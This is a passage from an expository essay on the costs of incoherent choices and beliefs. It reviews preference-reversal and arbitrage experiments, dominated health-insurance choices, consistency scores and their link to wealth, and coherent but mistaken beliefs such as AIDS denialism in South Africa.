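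Economists suspected that people reversed their preferences because they had too little at stake to think carefully. Braga recounts that David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979 but confirmed it. Among people who chose the safer bet, 70% of those playing for real money priced the long shot higher, compared with 56% of those who received a flat fee. But those playing for money also chose the safer bet less often, so these reversals fell slightly as a share of all choices, from 29% to 26%. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that money made people less coherent. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalysed the existing data and found that choices and prices agree better when people have a financial reason to state their true values.

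### The search for costs

Arkes and colleagues searched the literature for evidence that incoherence leaves people worse off. They found 107 articles on money pumps and transitivity, none of which described anyone repeatedly exploiting a real person's intransitive choices. Of the 1,036 articles they found on preference reversals and procedure invariance, only four tested whether reversals cost people money.

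The researchers also found little evidence of costs from framing, the effect of describing the same facts in different words. Their first search produced 11 articles, none of which showed a cost. They then checked the relevant references in a large review of framing and 237 later articles that cited the review. The only hints of a cost came from negotiation exercises, some of which counted towards business students' grades. Negotiators usually reached more agreements when the instructions described gains, but sometimes made more money between them when the instructions described losses, so it is hard to say which framing left them worse off.

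Another 200 publications dealt with the rule about added options that the polite dinner guest broke. None showed that breaking it cost anyone anything.

In October 2011, one of the three also asked the roughly 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people "less rich, less healthy" or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets that broke the rule of probability that two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all.

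Tversky and Kahneman had found the same mistake with real money in 1983. They offered students $25 if a sequence they chose came up somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. Many chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can't come up without it. The shorter sequence has about a 12.5% chance of appearing and the longer one about 8.1%, so the mistake costs about $1.10 on average.

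Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that these betting studies come close to showing a cost, but object that neither tested whether the mistake would persist under arbitrage. That is a fair question about how long the mistake would last, but the student loses the $1.10 even if no trader exploits the mistake.

They also grant that a lack of evidence for costs isn't evidence that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or they may have looked, found nothing and failed to get their results published. The first explanation seems more likely, since almost nobody appears to have looked. The 1,032 articles on reversals that didn't test for costs aren't evidence either way, which leaves only four experiments. The search on money pumps also looked for people who were exploited continually. A person who loses $2 once and then becomes more careful doesn't meet that standard,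 even though her incoherence cost her money.

Incoherent choices can harm people other than those who make them. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 judges, law professors and other jurists read rape cases that depended on a DNA match. 45% of the jurists voted to convict when the statistics were given as conditional probabilities, but only 32% did when the same statistics were given as plain counts, such as the number of people in 100,000 who would match by chance. The jurists lost nothing by this inconsistency, but a defendant could go to prison because of how an expert phrased the evidence.

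Incoherent choices might even earn people more money. Arkes and colleagues cite a study in which Nathan Berg, Catherine Eckel and Cathleen Johnson gave more than 800 people 72 decision problems. Those whose choices were inconsistent over time, or broke the rules of expected utility theory, earned more on average than those whose choices were coherent. This is a reason not to assume that coherence makes people richer, but earnings aren't always what people want most. Someone who always prefers a smaller sum now to a larger one later is consistent and earns less, but she may be getting what she wants.

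### Four experiments with a trader

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien ran the earliest of the four experiments, published in 1985. Participants chose from six pairs of bets and priced all twelve. The experimenters then took some participants through the three trades with real money, once for each pair in which they had reversed, and had everyone repeat the tasks. Braga reports the average results.

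| | People who met the trader | People who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals per person in the first run | 2.42 | 1.89 |
| Reversals per person in the second run | 1.60 | 1.68 |
| Price gap in the first run | $3.27 | $4.79 |
| Price gap in the second run | $1.77 | $3.41 |

The price gap is the difference between a person's prices for the two bets in a reversed pair, which is the amount she would lose in one round of arbitrage. Arkes and colleagues say that arbitrage reduced this gap by 39% but didn't reduce the number of reversals. In Braga's figures, reversals fell by about a third among people who had met the trader and by about a tenth among those who hadn't. But the first group started with more reversals and both groups ended with almost the same number, so it isn't clear how much of the fall was due to the trader.

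Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu got a much clearer result in 1990 by keeping only the trader in their experiment. Participants considered one pair of bets at a time, saying which bet they preferred and giving a price for each. If their answers conflicted, they lost money immediately and had to answer again until the answers agreed. Of 83 people, 29 gave conflicting answers on the first pair, and those 29 lost money an average of 1.7 times before they stopped.

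By the third and last pair, 40 people had lost money to the trader at least once. Only one of them reversed again, while six of the 43 who had never lost any did. Losing money seems to have taught people something that practice alone didn't. But Braga points out that these participants had no chance of playing the bets, so it didn't matter what they really thought of the bets. They could avoid losses just by making their answers match.

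In *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003), people initially reversed their preferences 33% of the time. The rate halved after three rounds of arbitrage and was below 5% after nine. People also became more consistent about hypothetical lotteries for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where no trader could exploit their inconsistency. They did this mainly by lowering their prices for long shots. Switching their choices to the long shots would have made their answers just as consistent, but sellers usually ask too much for those bets, so the prices were probably what needed correcting.

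Cherry and Shogren reported in 2007 that after three rounds of arbitrage, reversals disappeared in all but 2 of their 54 participants. They also explained money pumps to people with made-up examples, without taking anyone's money, and this had similar effects. So people may not need to lose money to correct their choices, as long as someone shows them how they could lose it.

Arkes and colleagues take the four studies as evidence that people quickly learn to avoid costly incoherence. The results support that, but they support the opponents of Arkes and colleagues equally well, because participants lost real money when their answers conflicted and stopped losing it by becoming more coherent. If coherence made no difference, they would have had nothing to learn. The experiments can't show how often this happens outside a laboratory, because the researchers supplied the trader in each one.

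### Without a trader

Most people rarely meet a money pump. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, remark that in ordinary life open money pumping is usually found only in confidence tricks. They suspect that people protect themselves more by simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than by having consistent preferences. Rarely meeting a money pump keeps the cost of incoherence low, but it also means that few people get the lesson the experimenters gave.

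A reversal can still cost someone money when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose the long shot is really worth $3 to a woman who prices it at $5, and she will receive a random offer for it between $0 and $10. If the offer is $4, she turns it down and keeps a bet worth $3 to her, so she is $1 worse off. Her mistake matters only if the offer is between $3 and $5. One offer in five falls in that range, and the average loss there is $1, so the mistake costs her 20 cents on average.

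Glenn Harrison made a similar calculation from the results of a real experiment. As Braga explains, Harrison put the expected cost at 0.64 cents per decision, because each decision had a 1 in 18 chance of counting. For a decision that did count, the cost was about 12 cents, on bets worth between $1.67 and $3.85 on average. Harrison thought such small amounts gave people hardly any reason to think harder.

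Braga replies that these figures are probably too low, because nobody can observe what a bet is worth to someone. If the woman in the example would be content with $1 for the long shot, her mistake costs 80 cents on average, four times as much. That is still a small sum, and if a person spends several minutes working out a better price, her time may easily be worth more than the money she gains.

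Repeated trading might correct people's incoherence even without arbitrage. James Cox and Grether auctioned each bet five times, with groups of five people competing to sell. In one version with real money, 75% of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the long shot in the first auction, but only 28% did in the fifth. But among those who chose the long shot, the share who asked more for the safer bet rose from 8% to 33%. Loomes and colleagues suggest that people in such auctions may simply move their prices towards the last market price. In these auctions that was the second-lowest price anyone had asked, so copying it would pull down the high prices for long shots and remove many reversals without improving anyone's reasoning.

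When Loomes and colleagues controlled for this effect, reversals no longer declined with repetition. They also explain why trading in a market can fail to correct mistakes. Suppose a woman asks $8 for a bet that is worth $4 to her, and the market price is $3. She correctly keeps the bet and has no reason to suspect that she asked far too much. She would notice a problem only if the market price rose to between $4 and $8.

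Experience and real money seem to make people's choices more coherent in some settings. Peter Bohm offered people 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months or 1,200 in fifteen months. When the payments were imaginary, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment priced the later one higher. In a test with real payments and 32 finance students, only 15% of those who chose the earlier payment did. But experience doesn't always prevent incoherent choices. Loomes and colleagues cite John List's finding that professional sports card dealers still showed a "more is less" effect, in which people value a set of goods less when it has extra items in it.

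### Choosing a worse health plan

People also make expensive mistakes when nobody has set a trap for them. In *Choose to Lose*, Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) studied 23,894 employees of an American company who chose their own health insurance. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how much of the medical bills employees paid themselves, including the deductible, which is the amount a patient pays each year before the insurer starts paying. Nearly every plan with a low deductible was dominated, meaning that an otherwise identical plan with a higher deductible was cheaper overall, no matter how ill the employee became.

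The next table gives a made-up example. One plan has a $750 deductible and costs $1,500 a year, and the other has a $1,000 deductible and costs $1,000 a year. Both insurers pay everything above the deductible.

| Medical bills in the year | Total cost with the $750 deductible | Total cost with the $1,000 deductible |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| $750 | $2,250 | $1,750 |
| $1,000 or more | $2,250 | $2,000 |

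The first plan always costs at least $250 more. Yet most of the employees chose dominated plans like this one, and overpaid by an amount equal to 24% of their premiums. Most of them didn't switch to a better plan the following year. Liu and Sydnor point to another study in which employees also routinely enrolled in dominated plans.

Many employers add to what their staff save for retirement, but some employees also miss out on this money. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) treats this as a puzzle related to employees' choice of bad health plans. Missing out isn't always a mistake, because someone who needs her whole salary for rent may have good reason not to lock any of it away. But James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian found in 2011 that more than a third of employees over 59½ at seven companies were missing out, although they could have withdrawn the money without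 penalty. Explaining this to them hardly changed what they saved, whereas the people who met a trader in the laboratory learned quickly.

*The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) disputes the view that people's biases are both persistent and costly in real life. The health plan choices were both, which is some evidence against the general claim that costly errors don't last, but it is less clear that those choices were incoherent.

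These employees seem to violate dominance, the rule against choosing an option that leaves one worse off than another would, whatever happens. Suppose an employee cares only about the total cost, understands both plans and has worked out the figures in the table. If she still picks the lower deductible, she is incoherent, because her choice conflicts with her beliefs and preferences. If she instead wrongly believes that a low deductible saves money for anyone who is often ill, her choice is consistent with that belief.

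Experiments in Bhargava (2015) make the second explanation more likely for many people. Most participants chose dominated plans even from a menu of just four, which differed only in price and deductible, so a confusing menu wasn't the main problem. Most couldn't work out basic differences in the plans' value. They seemed to pick a plan to suit their health and their attitude to risk, without comparing total costs.

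In an intermediate case, an employee knows what a deductible is and has the right figures in front of her but never does the subtraction. Like the man who lit a match to look into a petrol tank, she has true beliefs but fails to combine them. Full coherence would require her to notice what her beliefs imply, but local coherence would not if she was thinking only about deductibles.

These employees could all have transitive preferences. A person who always takes the plan with the lowest deductible ranks all the plans in a single order, so no trader could charge her for a series of swaps that ends with the plan she started with. Choosing from the plans in the table, she would still overpay by at least $250 a year.

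## Do more consistent people do better in life?

People can make expensive mistakes, such as overpaying for health insurance, without being incoherent, so these mistakes can't show whether coherence helps on average. Economists who study this question usually measure choice consistency, which is how closely a person's observed choices match those that maximizing some single utility function would produce.

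### How economists score consistency

Suppose a woman spends $20 on meat and vegetables in January and another $20 in February. In January meat costs $2 a kilo and vegetables cost $1. In February the prices are reversed.

| Basket | Cost at January prices | Cost at February prices |
|---|---|---|
| Bought in January: 8 kg of meat, 4 kg of vegetables | $20 | $16 |
| Bought in February: 2 kg of meat, 9 kg of vegetables | $13 | $20 |

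In January she could have bought the February basket and kept $7, so she seems to prefer the January basket. In February she could have bought the January basket and kept $4, so she seems to prefer the February one. If she always likes having more food, no single utility function explains both purchases. The purchases violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which requires that a shopper never buy one basket when another costs less and her choices reveal, directly or through a chain of other choices, that she likes the cheaper one at least as much.

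The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices obey GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with quantity fits all of them. Shah showed that any behaviour fits some utility function, but he let the agent value anything. An economist testing for GARP assumes in advance that the shopper values amounts of meat and vegetables, so her choices can fail the test.

Many people fail the consistency test at least slightly, and economists usually measure by how much with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). They count a purchase as evidence against another basket only if that basket would have cost less than a given fraction of what the shopper spent. The CCEI is the largest fraction at which her choices no longer contradict each other. For this shopper it is 0.80. At that fraction, her February purchase no longer counts against the January basket, because that basket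 would have cost exactly 80% of what she spent, and only her January purchase still counts. A score of 1 means perfect consistency, while 0.80 means that a utility function fits her choices if we allow for her wasting up to 20% of her budget.

### Consistency and household wealth

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) asked 1,182 Dutch adults online to make 25 choices involving risk. In each choice, participants divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one, drawn at random, would pay out. Points usually cost more in one account than in the other, and the prices changed each time. The researchers paid each participant for one of the 25 choices, at €0.25 a point.

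The average CCEI was 0.881, so budgets would have to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. High-income participants scored 3.3 percentage points higher than low-income participants, and participants over 65 scored 5.1 points lower than those under 35.

The participants belonged to a survey panel whose members also report their savings, debts and property. Choi and colleagues compared the score of the person who handled each household's finances with the household's wealth, excluding pensions. Among 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) went with about 18% more wealth. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 3% to 33%. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 15% to 19%. These comparisons hold constant the household's income and family structure, and the finance manager's age, sex, education and occupation.

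The estimate barely changed when the researchers also controlled for conscientiousness, attitudes to risk, past income or expected lifespan. Any of these might have explained the link. Conscientious people, for example, might both save more and concentrate harder on an experiment.

The researchers started with 703 households but dropped the 74 whose debts exceeded their assets, because the main analysis uses the logarithm of wealth, which doesn't exist for negative numbers. Excluding them is a drawback, because bad decisions may have done the most harm in those households. When the researchers measured wealth in euros and included these households, more consistent people were still richer, but the evidence was slightly weaker.

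The less consistent households seem unlikely to have lost their money to traders. More consistent finance managers kept less of the household's wealth in current and savings accounts, and a score one standard deviation higher went with a chance of owning a home that was 4.7 percentage points higher. Dutch tax law strongly favours homeowners, so buying may often have been the better decision. The experiment may therefore measure how well people compare options with numbers attached, a skill that also helps with mortgages. Or owning investments may raise people's scores, because they are already used to dividing money between risky accounts. The study didn't randomly assign some households to become more consistent, so it can't show that doing so would make anyone richer.

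### Is consistency a general trait?

Choi and colleagues think their score reflects an ability people use in many kinds of decision. If so, someone who makes consistent choices about points should also make consistent choices about groceries. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had records of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months, and the customers also made 22 choices between risky accounts.

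The average scores were almost the same, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But the correlation between a customer's two scores was effectively zero (−0.011). Three other measures of consistency gave similar results.

People who were more consistent in one experimental task did tend to be more consistent in others. A separate group of 302 customers divided money between two risky accounts, between themselves and another participant, and between ham and tomatoes. The correlations between their consistency scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.41. For supermarket purchases, the correlations were only −0.05 to 0.17 between different pairs of foods and 0.11 to 0.19 between different pairs of years.

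However, supermarket records are a poor guide to a person's coherence. Chen and colleagues calculated each customer's price for meat by dividing the shelf cost of all the meat she bought in a month by its weight. A customer who switched from mince to steak would therefore seem to face a higher price for meat, even if nothing in the shop had changed. Customers' tastes also changed with the seasons, shifting towards vegetables in spring. Such changes aren't incoherent, but they can produce GARP violations when economists analyse the whole year together. Random purchases would have scored 0.847 on average in the supermarket, compared with 0.635 in the experiment, so a high supermarket score is weaker evidence of coherence.

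The experimental scores are unreliable too. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) compared repeated measurements of the same people in eight datasets. The CCEI's reliability was between about 0.2 and 0.6, where 1 is perfect, and it was 0.50 for the Dutch data. In one of their own experiments, people shared money with a friend using a diagram, a slider or a list of options, and their scores often depended on which they used. The group's average score predicted a person's next score better than her own previous score did. Nitsch and colleagues suspect this is mainly because most people are quite consistent, so there are few real differences to detect.

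Unreliable scores make correlations look weaker than they are. Two scores that each have a reliability of 0.5 will correlate at only about √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 even when they measure the same trait. The correlation of 0.41 between the risk and sharing tasks is therefore quite high.

Unreliable scores don't fully explain why consistency in the experiment wasn't correlated with consistency in the supermarket. Supermarket scores from different years correlate at about 0.15, which can serve as a rough estimate of their reliability. If a single trait lay behind both the experimental and supermarket scores, they should correlate at about √(0.5 × 0.15), or 0.27. A correlation that large would have been easy to find among 1,055 people. So there may be a fairly general skill at dividing points and money on a screen, but it doesn't seem to be the skill that makes someone a consistent shopper. Customers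 who shopped more often were more consistent in the supermarket but not in the experiment.

Chen and colleagues didn't measure wealth, so their result doesn't contradict the Dutch one. A skill that people use only for unfamiliar problems with numbers could help them choose a pension or a mortgage, even if it has no effect on how they buy cabbage.

### When inconsistent people earned more

Inconsistent people earned more in a Canadian experiment. Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?*, asked 881 people to make 40 choices about when to receive money and 32 about risk. Some of the timing questions offered $65 today or a larger sum in a month. Others offered $65 in a year or the same larger sum in a year and a month. The interest for waiting ranged from 5% to 200% a year. Someone who demands 100% interest to wait a month from today, but accepts 20% to wait a month starting a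 year from now, is time-inconsistent. Of the 881 people, 758 were time-inconsistent at least once.

The researchers added up the average value of each person's 72 choices, reducing future payments by 5% a year. Totals differed by up to $1,159 between participants. Time-inconsistent people's totals averaged $213 more than consistent people's, although nobody took home the full amount for all 72 choices.

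This happened because most consistent people were consistently impatient or afraid of risk. When Berg, Eckel and Johnson compared waits that began today with waits that began in a year, the most common pattern among consistent people was to refuse to wait at any interest rate. Someone who always refuses to wait gets the lowest possible total on the timing questions, while someone who always agrees to wait is just as consistent and gets the highest. If more of the consistent people had been patient, the same calculation would have favoured consistency. The result is good evidence that consistency doesn't guarantee high earnings, but not that contradicting oneself is profitable.

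Berg, Eckel and Johnson also report that people who violated expected utility theory had totals $112 higher on average. Their main test used two choices, each between $60 for certain and a coin toss. The first toss paid $120 or nothing, and the second paid $80 or $40. They counted people as violating the theory if they accepted one toss and refused the other, unless other answers suggested they were neutral about risk.

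But expected utility theory doesn't require people to have the same attitude to risk at every amount. Suppose someone's utilities for $0, $40, $60, $80 and $120 are 0, 50, 60, 75 and 80. The first toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40, so she prefers the certain $60. The second has an expected utility of 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 50 = 62.5, so she prefers to toss. Both choices follow the theory. This pair of choices alone accounts for 422 of the 553 people the researchers classed as violators, and many of those 422 may have been coherent.

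A low total isn't always a failure either. A man who turns down $195 in a year for $65 today may have rent due, or may doubt that the researchers will be around to pay him later. A Dutch couple who spent their savings on travel and grandchildren may have got what they wanted. More money helps with most goals, so wealth is a reasonable rough measure of success, but it understates the success of people who enjoy spending.

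### Avoiding what nobody wants

One way to reduce this problem is to count outcomes that almost nobody wants. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015), in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, asked 360 adults in Pittsburgh about 41 such outcomes, from bankruptcy to sunburn blisters. They also took six tests of decision-making competence, only two of which mainly test whether a person's own answers fit together.

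| Test | What earns a good score | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to framing | Answering the same way when the wording changes | Coherence |
| Consistency in risk perception | Giving probabilities that fit together | Coherence |
| Recognizing social norms | Judging correctly what other people think is acceptable | Accuracy |
| Under/overconfidence | Being as confident as one's knowledge justifies | Accuracy |
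| Applying decision rules | Finding the option that a given rule selects | Skill in following a rule |
| Resistance to sunk costs | Ignoring money that one can't get back | A principle of good choice |

People whose combined scores were in the top half had experienced 24.8% of the bad outcomes that could have happened to them, compared with 32.3% in the bottom half. The differences were largest for some of the more serious problems. Among people who had rented a home, 3.4% of the top half had been evicted before the lease ran out, compared with 23.6% of the bottom half. Credit card debt of more than $5,000, however, was more common in the top half, perhaps because banks lend more to people with better prospects.

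Poverty accounts for part of the difference. A tenant with no savings can lose her home after one missed pay cheque, however well she makes decisions. When Parker and colleagues held age and social class constant, the link between competence and bad outcomes shrank from −0.26 to −0.15 on a standardized scale. Even the smaller figure may overstate the link, because they measured people's class only by the community organization that had recruited them.

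The combined score also mixes coherence with other skills, so it can't show that coherence in particular keeps people out of trouble. These skills are only weakly correlated. Among the 346 people in *The Fatalistic Decision Maker*, resistance to framing correlated at 0.23 with applying decision rules, 0.18 with recognizing social norms, and 0.00 with resistance to sunk costs. A person who gives the same answer however a question is worded may still keep putting money into a failing business.

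### Are people with coherent beliefs more accurate?

Accuracy is useful for almost any goal, so researchers can study it without having to know what people want. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, interviewed 133 men at a large economics conference, nearly all economists, about the blood test for prostate cancer. They told each man that 5% of men in their fifties with no symptoms test positive, and that 2.5% have the disease. They then asked how likely a man with a positive result is to have cancer, and how likely a man with cancer is to test positive.

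The answer to the first question should be exactly half the answer to the second. If q is the share of men who both have cancer and test positive, the first answer should be q/5% and the second q/2.5%. If q is 1.7%, for example, the answers are 34% and 68%, which match the published estimates. A man who knows nothing about the test can still be coherent by answering 10% and 20%.

To measure accuracy separately, the researchers asked how likely an American man is to be diagnosed with prostate cancer in his lifetime, and how likely he is to die of it. The published figures were 17.7% and 2.8%. Among the 125 men who answered all the questions, the correlation between incoherence and inaccuracy was −0.042. The 24 men whose answers about the test were perfectly coherent were less accurate on average than the others, and included the two least accurate men of all.

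However, this comparison involves beliefs about different things. People can use arithmetic to make two probabilities about a blood test fit together, but they need medical knowledge to estimate how many men die of prostate cancer. Coherence between two beliefs is no reason to expect accuracy about something else.

The study's figures do show a link between coherence and accuracy when both are measured on the same belief. Since 5% of men test positive and only 2.5% have cancer, at most half of those who test positive can have it. Yet 36 men put the chance of cancer after a positive test above 50%. The researchers grouped them with the men who made other gross logical errors, 45 in all. This group's average estimate was about 66%, almost twice the published 34%, while the other 80 men averaged about 30%. (These are geometric averages, which limit the effect of very high answers.) The difference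 follows partly from how the groups were defined, because an estimate above 50% was itself counted as an error. Still, it shows how coherence can improve accuracy, since a person who knows some facts can use it to rule out answers that conflict with them.

Forecasting studies allow a better comparison because researchers can measure coherence and accuracy on the same questions. In 2013, Christopher Karvetski, David Mandel and colleagues asked each forecaster for several related probabilities. They adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, then combined everyone's answers, giving more weight to people whose original answers were more coherent. The combined forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than a simple average.

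De Bona and Staffel's theorem explains why the adjustment helps, since moving to the nearest coherent credences reduces error whatever the truth is. It doesn't explain why giving more weight to coherent people helps. That weighting works only if their answers tend to be better already, so its success is some evidence that more coherent people tend to be more accurate.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami got a larger improvement with intelligence analysts in 2018. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 1, then averaged them across analysts. Together, these two steps reduced the average error by 61%. Averaging usually improves a group's estimates anyway, so the reduction can't all be attributed to coherence.

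In 2017, Barbara Mellers and colleagues tested the coherence of "superforecasters", the best performers in a large tournament on predicting world events. The superforecasters did at least as well as less accurate forecasters and undergraduates. But superforecasters also tend to do well on intelligence tests and to work hard at their forecasts, and either intelligence or effort could explain both their coherence and their accuracy.

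### Does intelligence explain the link?

Intelligence could also explain why the more consistent Dutch households were richer. Choi and colleagues checked this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

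Each additional correct answer was associated with about 12% more wealth. Holding the test score constant reduced the link between consistency and wealth by only about 13%. But a three-question test measures intelligence very roughly, and only 467 of the 1,182 participants had taken it. The researchers gave an average score to household finance managers who hadn't. Controlling for such a rough measure removes only part of the effect of intelligence, so intelligence could explain much more of the link than 13%.

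Other results suggest that intelligence and consistency are only weakly related. In the Dutch study, scores for the two correlated at only 0.19. Chen and colleagues gave their participants seven visual puzzles from an intelligence test, and people who solved more of them were not reliably more consistent in either the experiment or the supermarket. They did make fewer plain mistakes, such as putting more points in the more expensive account when swapping the two amounts would have given the same chances for less money. Participants with high family incomes also made fewer of these mistakes, but weren't reliably more consistent.

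Choi and colleagues calculated a stricter score for the Dutch participants that penalized plain mistakes as well as inconsistency. It added nothing to the ordinary consistency score's prediction of wealth. It should have improved the prediction if avoiding plain mistakes were what made people rich, so the result is some evidence that consistency itself matters, although the stricter score may just have been noisier.

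*Decision-making ability, psychopathology, and brain connectivity* describes a broader measure, "decision acuity", which combines adolescents' and young adults' results on several tasks. People whose choices were less variable scored higher on it. Scores rose with IQ, but they were also related to mental health in ways that IQ didn't explain. The overview *Decision-making competence* suggests that competence may depend on motivation, experience and emotional control as well as on intelligence. Any of these could help a person both answer consistently in an experiment and pay her bills on time.

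The mixed results make sense if consistency has different causes in different settings. People who are careful with numbers have an advantage in an unfamiliar task with points and prices, and they may also manage their savings well. At the supermarket, experience matters more. In the Canadian timing questions, the easiest way to be consistent was to refuse every offer to wait, which kept totals low. Some people may score well in the Dutch and Chinese experiments by following a simple rule. Someone who always puts the same number of points in each account gets a perfect CCEI of 1 without comparing prices. Chen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the participants in their second experiment stayed near the middle whenever the two prices were similar.

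## Can an agent be fully coherent and still fail?

Someone who always splits her points equally between two accounts is at least sure of being paid. Choi and colleagues describe an investor who wastes money by putting all her points in the first account, whatever the prices. She also gets a perfect consistency score, a CCEI of 1, because her choices maximize a utility function in which only points in the first account have value.

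Suppose that in one choice she can have either 50 points in the first account or 100 in the second. Each point is worth €0.25, so if she chooses the first account, she takes a 50% chance of €12.50 when she could have had a 50% chance of €25. No attitude to risk can justify this if she prefers more money to less. Of the 1,182 Dutch participants, 29 almost always put everything in the same account.

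Choi and colleagues' stricter score detects this mistake by adding a mirror image of every choice, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. In her actual choice, the investor takes 50 points in the first account when 50 in the second would have cost half as much. In the mirror image, the second account costs twice as much as the first, and she takes her 50 points there. These choices contradict each other, so her score for the pair is only 0.5. Adding the mirror images lowered the average participant's score from 0.881 to 0.733.

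Whether the investor is fully coherent depends on what she believes. If she knows that both accounts are equally likely to pay and wants as much money as possible, her choice conflicts with her own belief and goal, so she is not fully coherent even though her preferences are consistent. If she is convinced that the computer always picks the first account, she is fully coherent, but she still loses money because she is wrong about the computer.

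### Coherent and wrong

Coherence can't guarantee success because it requires an agent's attitudes to fit together but doesn't require them to match the facts. Whatever the facts are, a perfectly coherent agent could be almost certain that they are different. If its goals depend on those facts, it will tend to choose badly. It may even fail more reliably than an incoherent agent, because it applies the same mistake to every decision.

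To illustrate this, Arkes and colleagues compare the doctor whose credences add up to slightly more than 100% with someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% sure that it does. HIV does cause AIDS, so the doctor is far more accurate.

| | Coherent denier | Incoherent doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that HIV causes AIDS | 0.01 | 0.999 |
| Credence that it does not | 0.99 | 0.01 |
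| Sum | 1 | 1.009 |
| Sure loss to a bookmaker on $1 bets | None | 0.9 cents |
| Squared error | 1.96 | 0.0001 |

Suppose both want their patients to live as long as possible. They know that antiretroviral drugs add 6.7 years to a patient's life if HIV causes AIDS, and they think the side effects take away six months in any case. The denier expects a benefit of 0.01 × 6.7 = 0.067 years, less than a month, so she withholds the drugs and her patients lose years of life. The doctor expects a benefit of more than 6.6 years whichever of his two credences he relies on, so he prescribes the drugs, although a bookmaker could take almost a cent from him.

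South Africa's government acted on such beliefs. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki announced that one of these drugs was toxic, and then questioned whether HIV causes AIDS. Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, calculated that more than 330,000 people died because the government didn't start a feasible treatment programme in time.

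For each year from 2000 to 2005, they estimated what share of patients the government could have treated, subtracted the share it did treat, and multiplied the difference by the number of AIDS deaths. In 2005, they thought it could have treated 50% of patients, but it treated 23%. With 320,000 deaths that year, the gap of 27 percentage points comes to 86,400 lives. The total for all six years, 334,300, depends heavily on the 50% estimate. It falls to 226,800 if the government could have reached only 40% of patients by 2005, and rises to 503,300 if it could have reached 70%. The higher figure is plausible, since neighbouring Namibia reached 71% and Botswana 85%. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* compares this with Nicoli Nattrass's earlier estimate that the country could have prevented about 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007 by matching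 the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy.

These estimates don't show how coherent Mbeki's government was, because nobody measured its members' credences. Lack of money also limited what it could do, although Chigwedere and colleagues point out that the government restricted even a drug that the manufacturer had offered free. The argument that coherence isn't sufficient holds even if the government was incoherent, because a perfectly coherent government with the same beliefs would have had the same reason to withhold the drugs.

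### When evidence changes nothing

One might expect a coherent agent to correct such mistakes as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule tells it how to update. The odds of a claim are the agent's credence in it divided by its credence in the negation, and the rule is:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio below 1 lowers the agent's credence in the claim, and a ratio above 1 raises it.

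Suppose a woman with HIV is 99% sure that drug companies are conspiring to hide the fact that their drugs don't work. She then reads about a trial in which the drugs worked. She thinks there was a 90% chance of that report if the drugs work, and also a 90% chance if there is a conspiracy, because conspirators would fake trials. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so she remains 99% sure. A hundred more successful trials would make no difference, for the same reason. She wants to live and follows Bayes' rule perfectly, but she refuses the drugs that would save her.

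The result depends on how often she expects the conspirators to fake a success. The table shows her credence in the conspiracy after several successful trials, assuming she treats the trials as independent.

| Chance of a reported success if there is a conspiracy | Likelihood ratio | After 5 trials | After 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.33 | 29% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 100% | 1.11 | 99.4% | 99.6% |

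In the last row, every successful trial makes her more suspicious. Coherence limits this, because she can't coherently take both successes and failures as evidence for a conspiracy. If she thinks that conspirators would always report a success, a single reported failure should convince her that there is no conspiracy. But if her likelihood ratio is exactly 1, a reported failure shouldn't change her mind either, because she gives it a 10% chance whether or not there is a conspiracy.

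Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, argues that believing in a conspiracy justifies ignoring some evidence but not all of it, because conspirators can't tamper with everything. Someone who thinks that drug companies are hiding the power of acupuncture can still notice that it hasn't cured his flu. The woman with HIV might see her friends recover on the drugs. To ignore that, she would have to believe that the conspirators had staged the recoveries too, or that something else had caused them. Napolitano considers it irrational to believe in a conspiracy so firmly that no evidence one might normally come across could change one's mind.

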